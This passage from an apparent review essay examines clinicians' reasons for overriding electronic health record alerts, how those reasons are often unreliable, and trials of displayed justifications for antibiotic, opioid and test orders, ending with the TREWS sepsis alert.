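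If an ordering session triggered several alerts and at least one was critical, the veterans' system asked for a single comment and recorded it against all of them. A sensible comment about one pair of drugs could therefore also appear as the justification for another pair that the prescriber had never considered.

Menus prevent blank entries but create other errors. The ten US sites that Wright and colleagues studied each offered between 3 and 100 reasons. Clinicians chose reasons irrelevant to interactions 84,911 times, about 4% of all the reasons they gave. Wright and colleagues suggest that some users pick the first item or a random one to get on with the order. That would also produce many false entries that look relevant, and nobody could identify them from the log.

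Other entries become false when clinicians don't follow through on what they honestly intended to do. About 40% of the reasons in the same data were "will monitor or take precautions", but at nearly every site choosing such a reason did not order any monitoring. The clinician had to close the alert and remember to place a separate order. Some systems did not let doctors stop the older of two interacting drugs from the alert window, so a doctor who agreed with the alert and wanted to stop that drug had to override the alert, record an intention to stop the drug and then stop it separately. "Defer to pharmacist" was another option, although the software did not necessarily notify a pharmacist.

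Clinicians in the intensive-care units rejected 48 allergy alerts as inaccurate, usually correctly, but Rehr and colleagues found that only one of the underlying allergy entries was changed during the patient's stay. The others could keep triggering alerts. The hospital's previous record system had given doctors the option to delete a wrong allergy entry when they overrode the alert, but the commercial system that replaced it did not.

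### What happens when someone relies on them

A pharmacist who sees the reason "will monitor" may decide not to call the prescriber. One purpose of collecting reasons is to avoid such calls, but in the Harvard practices, skipping the call would often have removed a check on a patient whom nobody was monitoring. "Patient has already tolerated combination" carries a different risk, because a later clinician may read it as part of the patient's history. The charts did not support this reason in 15 of 78 cases.

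Used as audit evidence, such entries can make doctors look more or less careful than they were. A hospital could cite the 329,606 drug interaction reviews recorded in Riyadh, although thousands of them were responses to alerts about other problems. In a dispute over a patient's injury, an entry of "CCCC" could make a careful doctor look negligent, while a doctor who clicked the first respectable reason would appear to have thought about the alert, even though both may have spent the same two seconds on it.

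A hospital could also use these entries to train a model to predict which alerts clinicians will override, and then hide those alerts. In Riyadh, a model that hid every alert would have matched the physicians' decisions 95.2% of the time, but it would also have hidden the 11,122 drug-allergy alerts that they overrode. The pharmacists sampled 37 of these overrides and judged 14 to be wrong. If that sample is representative, between about 2,700 and 6,000 of the overrides were mistakes, and the training data would label each of those alerts as useless.

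Adding the recorded reasons to the training data would help little because two uninformative entries cover 81% of overrides. Training on a smaller set of cases whose charts reviewers have read is safer, but it costs far more per case, which is why the free labels in the log are attractive.

### Angry comments and broken alerts

Typed comments have been much more useful for finding faults in the alerts. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reading override comments noticed that some were furious. One alert was meant to recommend a beta blocker, a common heart drug, for patients with coronary disease who were not taking one. Clinicians had replied "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". The patients were taking a beta blocker, carvedilol, but the drug database classified it as an alpha/beta blocker, and the rule did not include that class.

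Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then searched for such faults systematically. They took the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments, read up to 50 comments for each and checked the complaints against patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classified 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement, together 27% of all the rules active in the system. A single alert that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough for the rule to count as broken, but some of the faults were large. One alert, meant to warn of low potassium in patients on the heart drug digoxin, also appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Fixing this cut the number of these alerts from 977 a week to 474.

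The researchers also tested ways to decide which rules to inspect first. Picking 20 of the 120 rules at random would turn up about 12 faulty ones. Ranking rules by how often clinicians commented on them put only 8 faulty rules in the top 20. Ranking them by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested annoyance gave 16, and using a statistical classifier trained on hand-labelled comments gave 17.

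These comments were voluntary, which probably explains much of the contrast with Riyadh. Someone who types "cyclosporine is eye drops!" is trying to correct a mistake, not just close the window like someone who types "S". The method can't detect rules that everyone dismisses without commenting, so 27% is a minimum.

Partners, now called Mass General Brigham, began emailing the day's comments to the team that maintains its alerts. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked there and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Clinicians at the two health systems left 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022. After one comment, a team discovered that carvedilol was missing from another list of beta blockers, in an alert for patients about to have heart surgery.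 Adding it reduced the number of alerts by 97%.

Feedback on a set of rule-based sepsis alerts led to a different fix. Clinicians kept reporting that their patients did not have sepsis and that they could not tell why the alerts had appeared, so the team rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values behind each one. The alerts appeared as often as before, but clinicians reportedly found them better. Neither health system had yet set up a similar way to collect feedback on predictive models, where the reason for an alert is harder to display.

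Reading the comments took the Boston team about an hour each working day, plus up to half an hour for checking charts. The team found that some clinicians had typed their passwords into the comment box and others had used it to send clinical messages. In response to an alert about metal implants and MRI scans, for example, clinicians wrote "implant is MRI compatible" or "please discuss with patient". These comments never reached the MRI staff, but the clinicians who wrote them might have believed that a colleague had received the safety message.

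Language models can now do much of the work of reading clinicians' override comments. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarize why clinicians had declined eight Vanderbilt alerts, based on 3,919 comments. Two physicians wrote their own summaries of the same comments, and five experts rated all the summaries on a five-point scale without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored higher for completeness, at 3.4 against 2.7, and about the same for accuracy and clarity. One physician had misread "ambulatory" as a reference to an outpatient clinic, when in these comments it meant that the patient was walking around.

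The model's summaries were sometimes too vague to act on. An engineer could not tell what to change from "specific medical circumstances", whereas one physician had noted that an alert about a clotting test was checking the wrong time. Newer models would probably be more specific. Liu and colleagues estimated that summarizing a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost only $8.17, but they did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts.

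The researchers had also removed blank, single-character and "ok" entries before giving the comments to GPT-4. A model can easily discard such entries, but the comments alone don't show whether a reason like "patient declined" is true. Summaries of the comments are therefore safer to use as a list of faults to investigate than as statistics on why clinicians override alerts.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) found the same mixture of promises and useful complaints in responses to a primary care alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode the alert 742 times, and in 89% of cases they chose a promise, such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" or "will review chart". They had few alternatives, since every option on the menu except "other" began with "will". In the 98 typed comments, some clinicians disagreed with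 the recommendation, while others wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible.

Hospitals are also looking for faulty alerts more systematically. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one alert that appeared because physicians had opened a medication review before the pharmacists had finished their part.

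## The time spent answering alerts in one academic hospital

The alert about unfinished medication reviews comes from Mayo Clinic, a US health system with large hospitals in Minnesota, Florida and Arizona. It interrupted staff about 300,000 times in the first half of 2023, and they closed it without acting 99% of the time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a small team at Mayo searched for misfiring alerts. Of the roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts the paper covers, this one had the most overrides.

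### Eleven alerts behind half the overrides

The team began with a reporting tool built into the record system. Mayo's software generated 51.1 million alerts in those six months, but 92.7% were passive or never appeared on a screen. About 3.7 million interrupted someone, roughly 2.7 million of them in the hospital. The team excluded drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings and counted a hospital alert as overridden if the user took no action on it. The published percentages imply about 2.3 million overrides, and eleven different alerts produced nearly half of them.

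The team sorted the overrides in two ways. Ranking every alert by its count was quick and required no knowledge of hospital routines. Sorting first by site, profession and department took more steps but showed who received each alert. Both methods identified the same alerts. The team also looked for sudden changes in which an alert's frequency at least doubled or halved.

Eight of the eleven alerts had steady counts. A panel of more than thirty clinicians, analysts and managers reviewed them and suggested why staff dismissed them. These are five of the eight:

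| Alert | Times shown | Override rate | Panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified | 303,166 | 99% | Physicians open the review before pharmacists finish |
| Emergency clinician not on the treatment team | 169,922 | 97% | It appears when an outpatient clinician opens the chart |
| Suicidal thoughts (for nurses) | 141,431 | 98% | It responds to diagnoses on the patient's long-term problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission |
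| Early discharge screening | 120,552 | 86% | Compliance rules call for an interruption |
| Incomplete transfusion record | 117,186 | 96% | Staff cannot complete the record during the encounter |

The panel attributed four of the eight alerts to regulatory requirements, and about half of all the interruptions came from alerts with some regulatory or compliance purpose. A hospital may keep such an alert even if nurses rarely need it.

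### An unfinished list and a new mask policy

The home-medication alert reminds physicians that nobody has verified the patient's list of home drugs, a job physicians share with pharmacists. It misfires when the physician starts before the pharmacist has finished, as does a similar alert about unverified allergies. If physicians had to explain these overrides, they would mostly answer, truthfully and thousands of times, that the pharmacist hasn't finished. Delaying the alert until then seems the obvious fix, but the study does not report any fix.

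Another alert, which appears when a patient's isolation precautions don't match a recorded infection, took more investigation. Its count rose sharply in April 2023, mostly because of one site, and it came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts. The panel was unfamiliar with it. A technical group checked the rule and found no logical error or recent change. A second group, which included clinicians from the site, found that the cause was probably that Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 and now required them only around high-risk patients.

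The alert also went to the wrong people. Infection-control specialists had wanted a list of patients to check, but a later version interrupted bedside nurses and other clinicians. Nurses at the site, many of them new to the role, considered this surveillance outside their job. The team recommended limiting the alert to infection-control staff and removing the pop-up.

The Mayo study provides good evidence about why alerts misfire. It also reports that this approach improved the hospital's alerts overall, but it gives no counts from after the redesign, so the evidence that the repairs worked is weak.

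### From seconds to hours

Khan and Schnipper cite an earlier study of a large academic health system, where clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive inpatient alerts, an average of about 4.8 seconds each. The Mayo team did not time the alerts in its study.

A smaller hospital makes a convenient example. HarmoniMD, a software vendor, quotes a 2025 analysis of an unnamed academic medical center that recorded 196,225 alerts in 2023 and an override rate of 93.5%. This is almost certainly not Mayo, where staff received more than ten times as many interruptive alerts in half the time. It is probably the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, which has 1,306 beds. The vendor gives an override rate of 98.9% for drug allergy alerts, and Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, report exactly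 that rate for Birmingham in the same year. The total is secondhand, but it will do for an estimate:

196,225 × 0.935 ≈ 183,500 overrides

183,500 × 4.8 seconds ≈ 245 hours a year

Clinicians across the hospital spend a total of about 40 minutes a day answering alerts, which is less than their complaints might lead one to expect. The total rises quickly if each override takes longer.

| Seconds per override | Basis | Hours a year |
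|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | Measured mean for interruptive inpatient alerts | 245 |
| 20 | Assumed time with a typed reason | 1,020 |
| 26 | Measured mean for a passive alert, without going on to the chart | 1,325 |
| 106 | Measured mean time on the patient in the five minutes after opening a passive alert | 5,400 |

The two longest times come from *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, a study of how primary-care doctors handled alerts that did not interrupt them. The doctors went straight to the patient's chart after 34% of the alerts. They kept the other alerts open for a mean of 26 seconds and a median of 15. They had chosen to open these alerts, so they probably read them more carefully than a resident reads a pop-up that interrupts an order.

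The bottom row is a rough estimate of the time needed to look into every alert, equal to the work of nearly three full-time doctors. At 4.8 seconds per alert, clinicians can't be looking into many of them. Requiring a typed reason would add about 775 hours of typing a year in this example, three times the original burden, without ensuring that anyone opened the chart.

Mayo's totals are much larger. At 4.8 seconds each, its 2.3 million overrides in six months take about 3,100 hours, or the work of three full-time employees. The home-medication alert accounts for 400 of those hours.

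In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians who postponed an alert about patients' smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the alert came back.

### What the hours leave out

These sums cover only the time spent answering the alert, not the time a doctor then needs to pick up the interrupted task. Newton and colleagues interviewed Australian junior doctors, one of whom said that an alert might make them lose two of the six pieces of information they were holding in their head. Another described having to cancel an order, stop what they were doing and go to the allergy section to work out what the alert meant.

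Interruptions may also cause errors. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* (2024) cites a study in which interrupting nurses as they gave medications raised the chance of procedural failures and clinical errors by more than 12%. That figure does not apply to doctors closing pop-ups, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If one override in 10,000 led to a serious mistake, the hospital in the example would have 18 such mistakes a year, which could easily matter more than the 245 hours.

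The sums also leave out any time that alerts save. Some of the Australian doctors valued alerts that spared them from remembering things. One wanted an alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day wondering whether they are.

Newton and colleagues interviewed doctors from ten hospitals in 2024 and 2025, and the results suggest that the time spent on an alert is a poor measure of fatigue. The doctors consistently found alerts tiring when they were ambiguous, slow to read or hard to act on. Over time, some began dismissing these alerts quickly too. If the average time per alert fell, a hospital couldn't tell whether its alerts had become clearer or its doctors had stopped reading them.

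Doctors objected when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived together (up to ten in a single encounter, by one account), but rarely to the number of alerts alone. Fatigue was worse on after-hours shifts, when a doctor might be covering several wards, and alerts competed with pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages. New doctors also learned about alerts from colleagues, some of whom complained as they clicked through them. When an alert went to a whole team, people gave it less priority because they shared responsibility for it.

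The doctors sometimes accepted having to give reasons. For important alerts, one said, "they force you to put a little bit of accountability against it." Another judged an alert's importance by how easy it was to dismiss, reasoning that a vital alert would not have a "not now" button. These comments support requiring reasons selectively, because if every alert requires one, doctors can't use the requirement to tell which alerts the hospital considers important.

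Some participants had seen patients miss doses or be prescribed drugs they were allergic to, and blamed alert fatigue. These are the recollections of 20 volunteers, so they can't show how often such harm occurs. As far as the researchers knew, none of the participants had used AI-generated alerts. Newton and colleagues suggest that doctors might accept more accurate alerts as automatically as they now reject existing ones.

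### Whether fewer alerts means less safety

The University of Rochester Medical Center in New York has published the before-and-after counts that the Mayo study lacks. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes a pop-up alert that the health system introduced at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It prompted clinicians to order infection precautions when they opened the chart of a patient with possible symptoms. By 2022 it was the most frequent interruptive alert in the system, appearing a median of 8,206 times a week. Even so, clinicians ordered the right precautions for only 23% of admitted patients with symptoms.

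The informatics team made three changes:

- In October 2022 it added a button for users who were not on the patient's care team. Alerts increased, probably in part because the button let people past the pop-up without switching it off, so it appeared again the next time they opened the chart.
- In February 2023 it required two symptoms instead of one. Alerts decreased, but the share of symptomatic patients with correct precautions fell to 14%.
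- In March 2023 it removed the pop-up from the hospitals and urgent care. When a doctor ordered a COVID test and marked the patient as symptomatic, the software now added any missing precautions to the order. Correct precautions rose to 61%.

Alerts fell by more than 80%, to 1,449 a week, and the remaining ones appeared in outpatient clinics. Doctors had previously ordered precautions an average of 20 minutes after the test, but now ordered them about a minute before it.

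The second change is the most informative about safety. Infection-prevention staff had worried that retiring the alert would reduce the use of precautions, and the fall from 23% to 14% suggests that their concern had some basis. The alert was annoying and usually failed, but it seems to have prompted some orders, so deleting it without a replacement might have made things worse.

The replacement worked better because it required less of doctors. They were already thinking about infection when they ordered a test, and the default order saved them from having to remember a separate one. The project had no control group, COVID-19 was changing during those months, and only orders were measured, not infections. Still, the jump from 14% to 61% coincided with the new design, and the gap between ordering the test and ordering precautions closed immediately.

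This result doesn't support replacing every pop-up with a passive notice. The tobacco study found that clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts than to passive ones, and it argued against switching the interruptive ones off. Rochester's order panel did more than a notice would, because it filled in the recommended action.

Drug allergy alerts seem like better candidates for removing outright. Masud and colleagues analyzed 101,492 of them in Birmingham. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug recorded as the patient's allergen. The others involved related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. The researchers estimate that the hospital might safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

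They did not test this. They assumed that a patient who had received a drug had tolerated it, but did not check the charts for reactions. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can also cause a reaction in a patient who tolerated them before. Suppressing 52% of the alerts would save little time, about 70 hours a year at 4.8 seconds per alert.

The stronger argument for suppressing pointless alerts is that they may keep clinicians from noticing the serious ones. Birmingham's clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same as the 98.9% for milder ones. Many of those overrides may have been correct, but the similarity suggests that the warnings about severe reactions did not stand out. No one has tested whether clinicians would take severe-reaction warnings more seriously if the pointless alerts disappeared.

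### Why adding is easier than deleting

Creating an alert is cheap. Khan and Schnipper cite a study that put the cost of a new drug alert at $252 to $518, plus 10% to 20% of that each year for upkeep. Removing one can take far more work. After Rochester's informatics team identified the COVID alert as a problem, it took more than a year and many hours of meetings to remove it from the hospitals. By the 4.8-second measure, the three changes saved about nine hours of clinicians' time a week.

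The Rochester team blamed a default assumption that an established alert must be useful, even when nobody has measured its effect. People proposing a new alert can usually point to a patient it might have helped, but deleting an alert saves each of many clinicians only a few seconds, and whoever proposes the deletion may be blamed if a patient later comes to harm.

At the Boston hospital that Khan and Schnipper studied, the committee that approved an alert also has to consider whether to retire it, and such committees are often reluctant. One person there cited incomplete medication lists as a problem that hospitals address with pop-ups because hiring and training pharmacy technicians costs more. Mayo's most overridden alert was about such lists. A hospital that deletes this kind of alert has to consider again whether to hire the staff.

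Sometimes nobody has the authority to delete an alert. In an interview published by the software company SeamlessMD, Hasan Ahmad, an informatics physician at the US health system Parkview, argues that every alert needs both a technical and a clinical owner. He recommends reviewing each alert at least once a year and the most frequent ones every three to six months. The Mayo team found that responsibility for an alert became unclear once it was in use, and reached a similar conclusion about ownership.

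Software can be an obstacle too. In *Challenges to reduce alert burden using current decision support infrastructure*, Colicchio, El Halta and colleagues describe trying to suppress allergy alerts for drugs that patients had already tolerated. They worked with two commercial record systems and a technical standard for connecting outside decision support to them. The systems' support for the standard let the researchers create new allergy alerts but not suppress the vendor-supplied ones. They could have inactivated the allergy entries instead, but they would have had to write and maintain a separate rule for every drug ingredient.

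## Antibiotic justifications displayed in the patient's chart

The reasons collected in Philadelphia and Riyadh led to little measurable improvement in what clinicians ordered. The strongest evidence that a written reason can change care comes from a randomized trial of antibiotic prescribing in primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Daniella Meeker, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues published the trial in *JAMA* in 2016. Clinicians who wanted to prescribe an antibiotic for an infection that rarely needs one had to write their reason in a part of the patient's chart that colleagues could read.

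### The prompt and its rivals

Viruses cause most colds, bronchitis and flu, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), is based on the suspicion that doctors know this and prescribe antibiotics anyway, which would explain why teaching them the guidelines has achieved so little.

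The prompt appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic and entered one of the listed diagnoses. It summarized the guideline and asked anyone who still wanted to prescribe to check a box and type a reason in their own words. It also warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". The prompt was a soft stop, and cancelling the order removed the requirement. It did not appear for patients with chronic conditions that made the guideline less likely to apply.

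The researchers called this "accountable justification" and tested it alongside two other interventions. "Suggested alternatives" showed clinicians a list of other treatments, such as cough medicines. "Peer comparison" was a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the 10% with the lowest rates of unnecessary prescribing. For those who weren't, the subject line was "You are not a top performer."

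The trial included 47 practices and 248 clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the interventions for 18 months. Every clinician received education on the guidelines.

| Group | Inappropriate prescribing at start | At month 18 | Change relative to control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
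| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

A difference of seven percentage points means about one fewer unnecessary antibiotic for every 14 visits. That is a large effect for a text box, and every value in the confidence interval is an improvement.

The control practices improved by 11 points, though, more than any intervention added. The clinicians were paid volunteers who knew that researchers were counting their antibiotics, and that alone may have made them more careful. A hospital using the prompt outside a study might start from a higher prescribing rate and see a different effect.

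### What happened when the prompt went away

The researchers then ended the interventions and tracked prescribing for another year, covering 7,489 visits. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news story on Linder and colleagues' 2017 follow-up paper, reports that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. The gap shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6, which was not statistically significant. In the peer comparison group, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and was still significantly below the control group's.

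The protocol expressed hope for "larger and more enduring effects" than education produces, but the effect of requiring justifications did not endure. If the prompt had taught clinicians something or given them a new habit, most of the improvement should have lasted after the prompt was removed. Instead, it seems to have affected only the order being placed, so a hospital that wants the benefit has to keep interrupting clinicians.

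Linder and colleagues suggested that clinicians may have quickly noticed that the prompts were gone, whereas the emails had not appeared on the screen in the same way. They also thought the emails might have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

### Reputation or inconvenience

Persell and colleagues proposed three ways the prompt might work. It shows clinicians what the profession expects. It exposes their decision to colleagues, so they may worry about their reputation. It also makes not prescribing the default, because only clinicians who prescribe have to do anything extra.

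The third of these includes inconvenience, since dropping the antibiotic is quicker than explaining it. The trial can't separate inconvenience from reputation because it had no group whose typed reasons stayed private. The fading of the effect doesn't separate them either, because the typing and the exposure ended on the same day. The peer comparison emails went to each clinician individually and had the longest-lasting effect, which is mild evidence that colleagues don't need to be watching.

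A later trial, *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022), studied opioid painkillers for new back pain, joint pain and headaches at 48 practices in Pennsylvania and Utah. Clinicians in the justification group had to type a reason and were told that it would be visible in the record. But the committees that govern the health systems' software asked the researchers to leave out the line saying that no justification had been given, so no such note appeared in the record when a clinician skipped the box.

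Requiring a justification had no statistically significant effect in this trial. The adjusted odds ratio for prescribing an opioid was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.18). The missing line may not explain this result, because the interval includes a halving of the odds and there were other reasons for a weak effect. The control group also got an alert with the guideline. Clinicians prescribed opioids at only 3.1% of visits, rather than the 15% to 20% the researchers had expected, which left little to reduce.

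Across all four groups, clinicians went ahead with 394 of the 447 opioid orders for which the study recorded an alert (88%). Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the clinicians had already decided before they reached the order screen. The 88% figure can't measure deterrence, because a doctor who expects to have to write a justification may never start the order. Clinicians wrote 703 opioid prescriptions at these visits, so about 300 went through without a recorded alert, unless the two counts cover different things.

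### Changing the diagnosis instead

The antibiotic prompt depended on the diagnosis the clinician entered. A clinician who wanted to prescribe antibiotics for bronchitis without justifying the prescription could record the diagnosis as pneumonia. This would also exclude the visit from the trial's main outcome, which counted only visits for conditions that don't warrant antibiotics. Enough of this relabeling, known as diagnosis shifting, would make prescribing appear to improve even though patients took the same drugs.

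The researchers looked for such relabeling in a pilot of the same three interventions among 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic and saw no sign of it (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*). Relabeling would have lowered the share of respiratory visits with diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics, but that share rose from 26% in the year before the pilot (851 of 3,276) to 29% during it (889 of 3,099). Antibiotic prescribing across all the respiratory diagnoses also fell, from 38.7% of visits to 24.2%, so the clinicians as a whole weren't prescribing as often as before under different diagnoses.

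These figures combine clinicians who had the justification prompt with clinicians who had no prompt to avoid. For respiratory diagnoses outside the main categories, such as cough and pneumonia, the odds of an antibiotic were 1.29 times as high with the justification prompt as without it. Relabeling by some doctors would raise these odds, but the confidence interval (0.92 to 1.80) is also consistent with no effect. The pilot makes widespread relabeling unlikely but can't rule out a small amount. In the opioid trial, Kraemer and colleagues thought that clinicians might have altered their coding to avoid alerts, but they had no way to test this.

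The pilot preceded the main trial and was the first of the studies that did not find the main trial's effect. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, and justification made no detectable difference (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.42 to 2.29). Clinicians wrote only 46 inappropriate prescriptions during the year, too few to compare the groups precisely. They also worked side by side in one clinic, so those without the prompt could have learned its message from colleagues who had it. The main trial reduced this problem by randomizing whole practices.

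Discouraging antibiotics could leave a bacterial infection untreated. To check for this, the pilot's researchers pulled the records of every patient who came back within 30 days with a bacterial respiratory infection. If the patient had left the first visit without an antibiotic, a physician who didn't know which group the clinician was in judged whether an antibiotic might have helped. An independent board reviewed these cases during the study, and the pilot ran for its full year, unlike the Philadelphia trial of a block on orders.

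### The same idea applied to unnecessary tests

The largest later test of displayed justifications took place at 60 primary-care practices around Chicago, with 371 clinicians. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, wanted to reduce three kinds of excessive care:

- prostate-specific antigen (PSA) tests, which screen for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 and over;
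- urine tests in women aged 65 and over without a specific reason;
- overly aggressive drug treatment of diabetes in patients aged 75 and over.

Alerts described the possible harms and, for the PSA test, included a statement that most of the clinician's colleagues rarely or never ordered it at that age. Clinicians who went ahead with either of the two kinds of test also had to type a reason, which appeared in the chart under the heading "Testing Justification". If they left the box empty, a line noting that no reason was given appeared, as in the antibiotic trial. The control practices received only a short course.

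After 18 months, the rate of PSA testing in the practices with alerts was 8.7 per 100 men lower than if they had followed the same trend as the control practices (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 10.2). In the researchers' model, the rate rose by 8.2 per 100 in the control practices and fell by only 0.4 in the practices with alerts, so the alerts seem to have prevented an increase more than they cut existing testing. Because of an error in the randomization, the practices with alerts also started with higher PSA testing rates. The researchers adjusted for this, but unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

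The urine result shows how a required justification can improve the record without changing care. Persell and colleagues counted a test as unjustified if the chart contained no diagnostic code that explained it. The alerts reduced unjustified tests by 5.5 per 100 women tested. But a clinician could lower that number by ordering the same test and adding a code, and the researchers acknowledge that the result shows better documentation, not necessarily less testing. Total urinalyses did fall by 1.0 per 100 women seen, so part of the reduction probably came from less testing.

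Overtreatment of diabetes, for which the alerts required no justification, fell by only 1.4 per 100 patients. The drop may have been small because doctors didn't have to explain themselves, but it is also harder to persuade a doctor to reduce a drug that a patient already takes than to skip a test. Persell and colleagues cite another randomized trial, by Ho and colleagues, which found no significant reduction from alerts that only stated recommendations against unnecessary care, including PSA screening. In a nonrandomized study of veterans in Los Angeles, however, a plain recommendation did reduce PSA tests. The opioid trial compared the same guideline alert with and without a displayed justification, but its result was too imprecise to show how much the justification adds.

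The alerts did not increase emergency visits or hospital stays for urinary infections or sepsis. The one warning sign was in the diabetes part of the trial, where more patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled went on to have very high levels in the practices with alerts. The difference was small, 0.47 per 100 patients, but it came from pressing doctors to do less for patients who needed some treatment.

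After the researchers switched these alerts off, the effect on PSA testing did not last but the effect on urine testing did, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). Perhaps clinicians had got used to adding a code, which takes little effort and would keep the measured rate down whether or not they ordered fewer tests.

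There is little evidence from other settings. *A Multifaceted Intervention Improves Prescribing for Acute Respiratory Infection for Adults and Children* describes a trial in emergency departments and urgent care that added several behavioral nudges to an antibiotic program together, so it is hard to attribute any effect to a single nudge. A completed telehealth trial, whose registry entry is reproduced on MedPath, tested feedback and commitments to careful prescribing, but not written justifications. The review *Opportunities and challenges in improving antimicrobial use during the era of telehealth* describes required justifications as workable in video visits but notes that there is little research on such measures in that setting.

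### When the alert is often wrong

All the trials of displayed justifications took place in outpatient care. Simple rules triggered the prompts, and experts had already agreed on the right answer. For an otherwise healthy patient with a cold, nearly every antibiotic prescription is a mistake, so any pressure not to prescribe improves care, whether the doctor gives in out of conviction, embarrassment or laziness.

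An alert from a model that is often wrong has no such protection. In the sepsis example earlier, 98 of the 114 alerts clinicians received were false. Suppose a hospital displayed a justification in the chart for every dismissal, and this pressure led clinicians to accept half of the false alerts they would otherwise have dismissed. Then 49 patients without sepsis would get tests or antibiotics they didn't need, while at most 16 patients with sepsis could benefit. A sepsis prompt would also reverse the antibiotic prompt's default, since doctors would have to explain withholding antibiotics rather than prescribing them.

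In two trials at 59 US community hospitals, an algorithm used patients' records to estimate their risk of infection with drug-resistant bacteria. Clinicians in both groups had to select a reason for prescribing an antibiotic, according to MDedge. In the intervention group, a pop-up also suggested a standard antibiotic when a clinician ordered a broad-spectrum one for pneumonia or a urinary infection early in a hospital stay and the patient's estimated risk was below 10%. Clinicians in that group also received monthly coaching and feedback.

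Broad-spectrum prescribing fell by 28.4% for pneumonia and 17.4% for urinary infections, according to The Hospitalist. CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* reports reductions of 28% and 35% in two later trials, without longer hospital stays. Both groups in the first two trials had to give a reason, so that requirement can't explain the difference between them. The prompt gave doctors a fact about the patient that they probably couldn't have worked out themselves, and the 10% threshold stopped it from appearing in doubtful cases. If the risk estimates were accurate, resistant bacteria would have made the advice wrong for fewer than one patient in ten, whereas the alert in the sepsis example is wrong for about six in seven.

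## Sepsis alerts that ask clinicians for an assessment

The antibiotic prompts made clinicians justify an order they had already decided on. Some sepsis alerts instead have clinicians judge whether the patient has sepsis. A prominent one is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model from Johns Hopkins University. By May 2019, five of the university's hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area were using it. People still cite its results, published in 2022, as evidence that clinicians will answer such alerts and that patients benefit when they do.

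### An alert that nobody had to answer

When the TREWS model flagged a patient, an icon appeared in the clinician's patient list, with no pop-up or pager message to interrupt them. Clicking the icon opened a page in the patient's chart that listed the measurements the model had used, with a star beside the most important ones. The page also showed the estimated risks of severe sepsis and death, and which treatments had begun. The clinician could then confirm that the patient currently had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information came in. A nurse could also screen the patient first and pass the alert on to a doctor.

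The hospitals asked clinicians for this evaluation but did not require it, and a doctor could treat sepsis without opening the page. Encouragement to complete it came more from people than from the software. Before the launch, educators met with clinicians and recruited local champions. Afterwards, weekly emails to the project's technical and clinical teams summarized how each unit was responding.

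Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and flagged 31,591 of them, or about 13 per hospital per day. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. It also reports that users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

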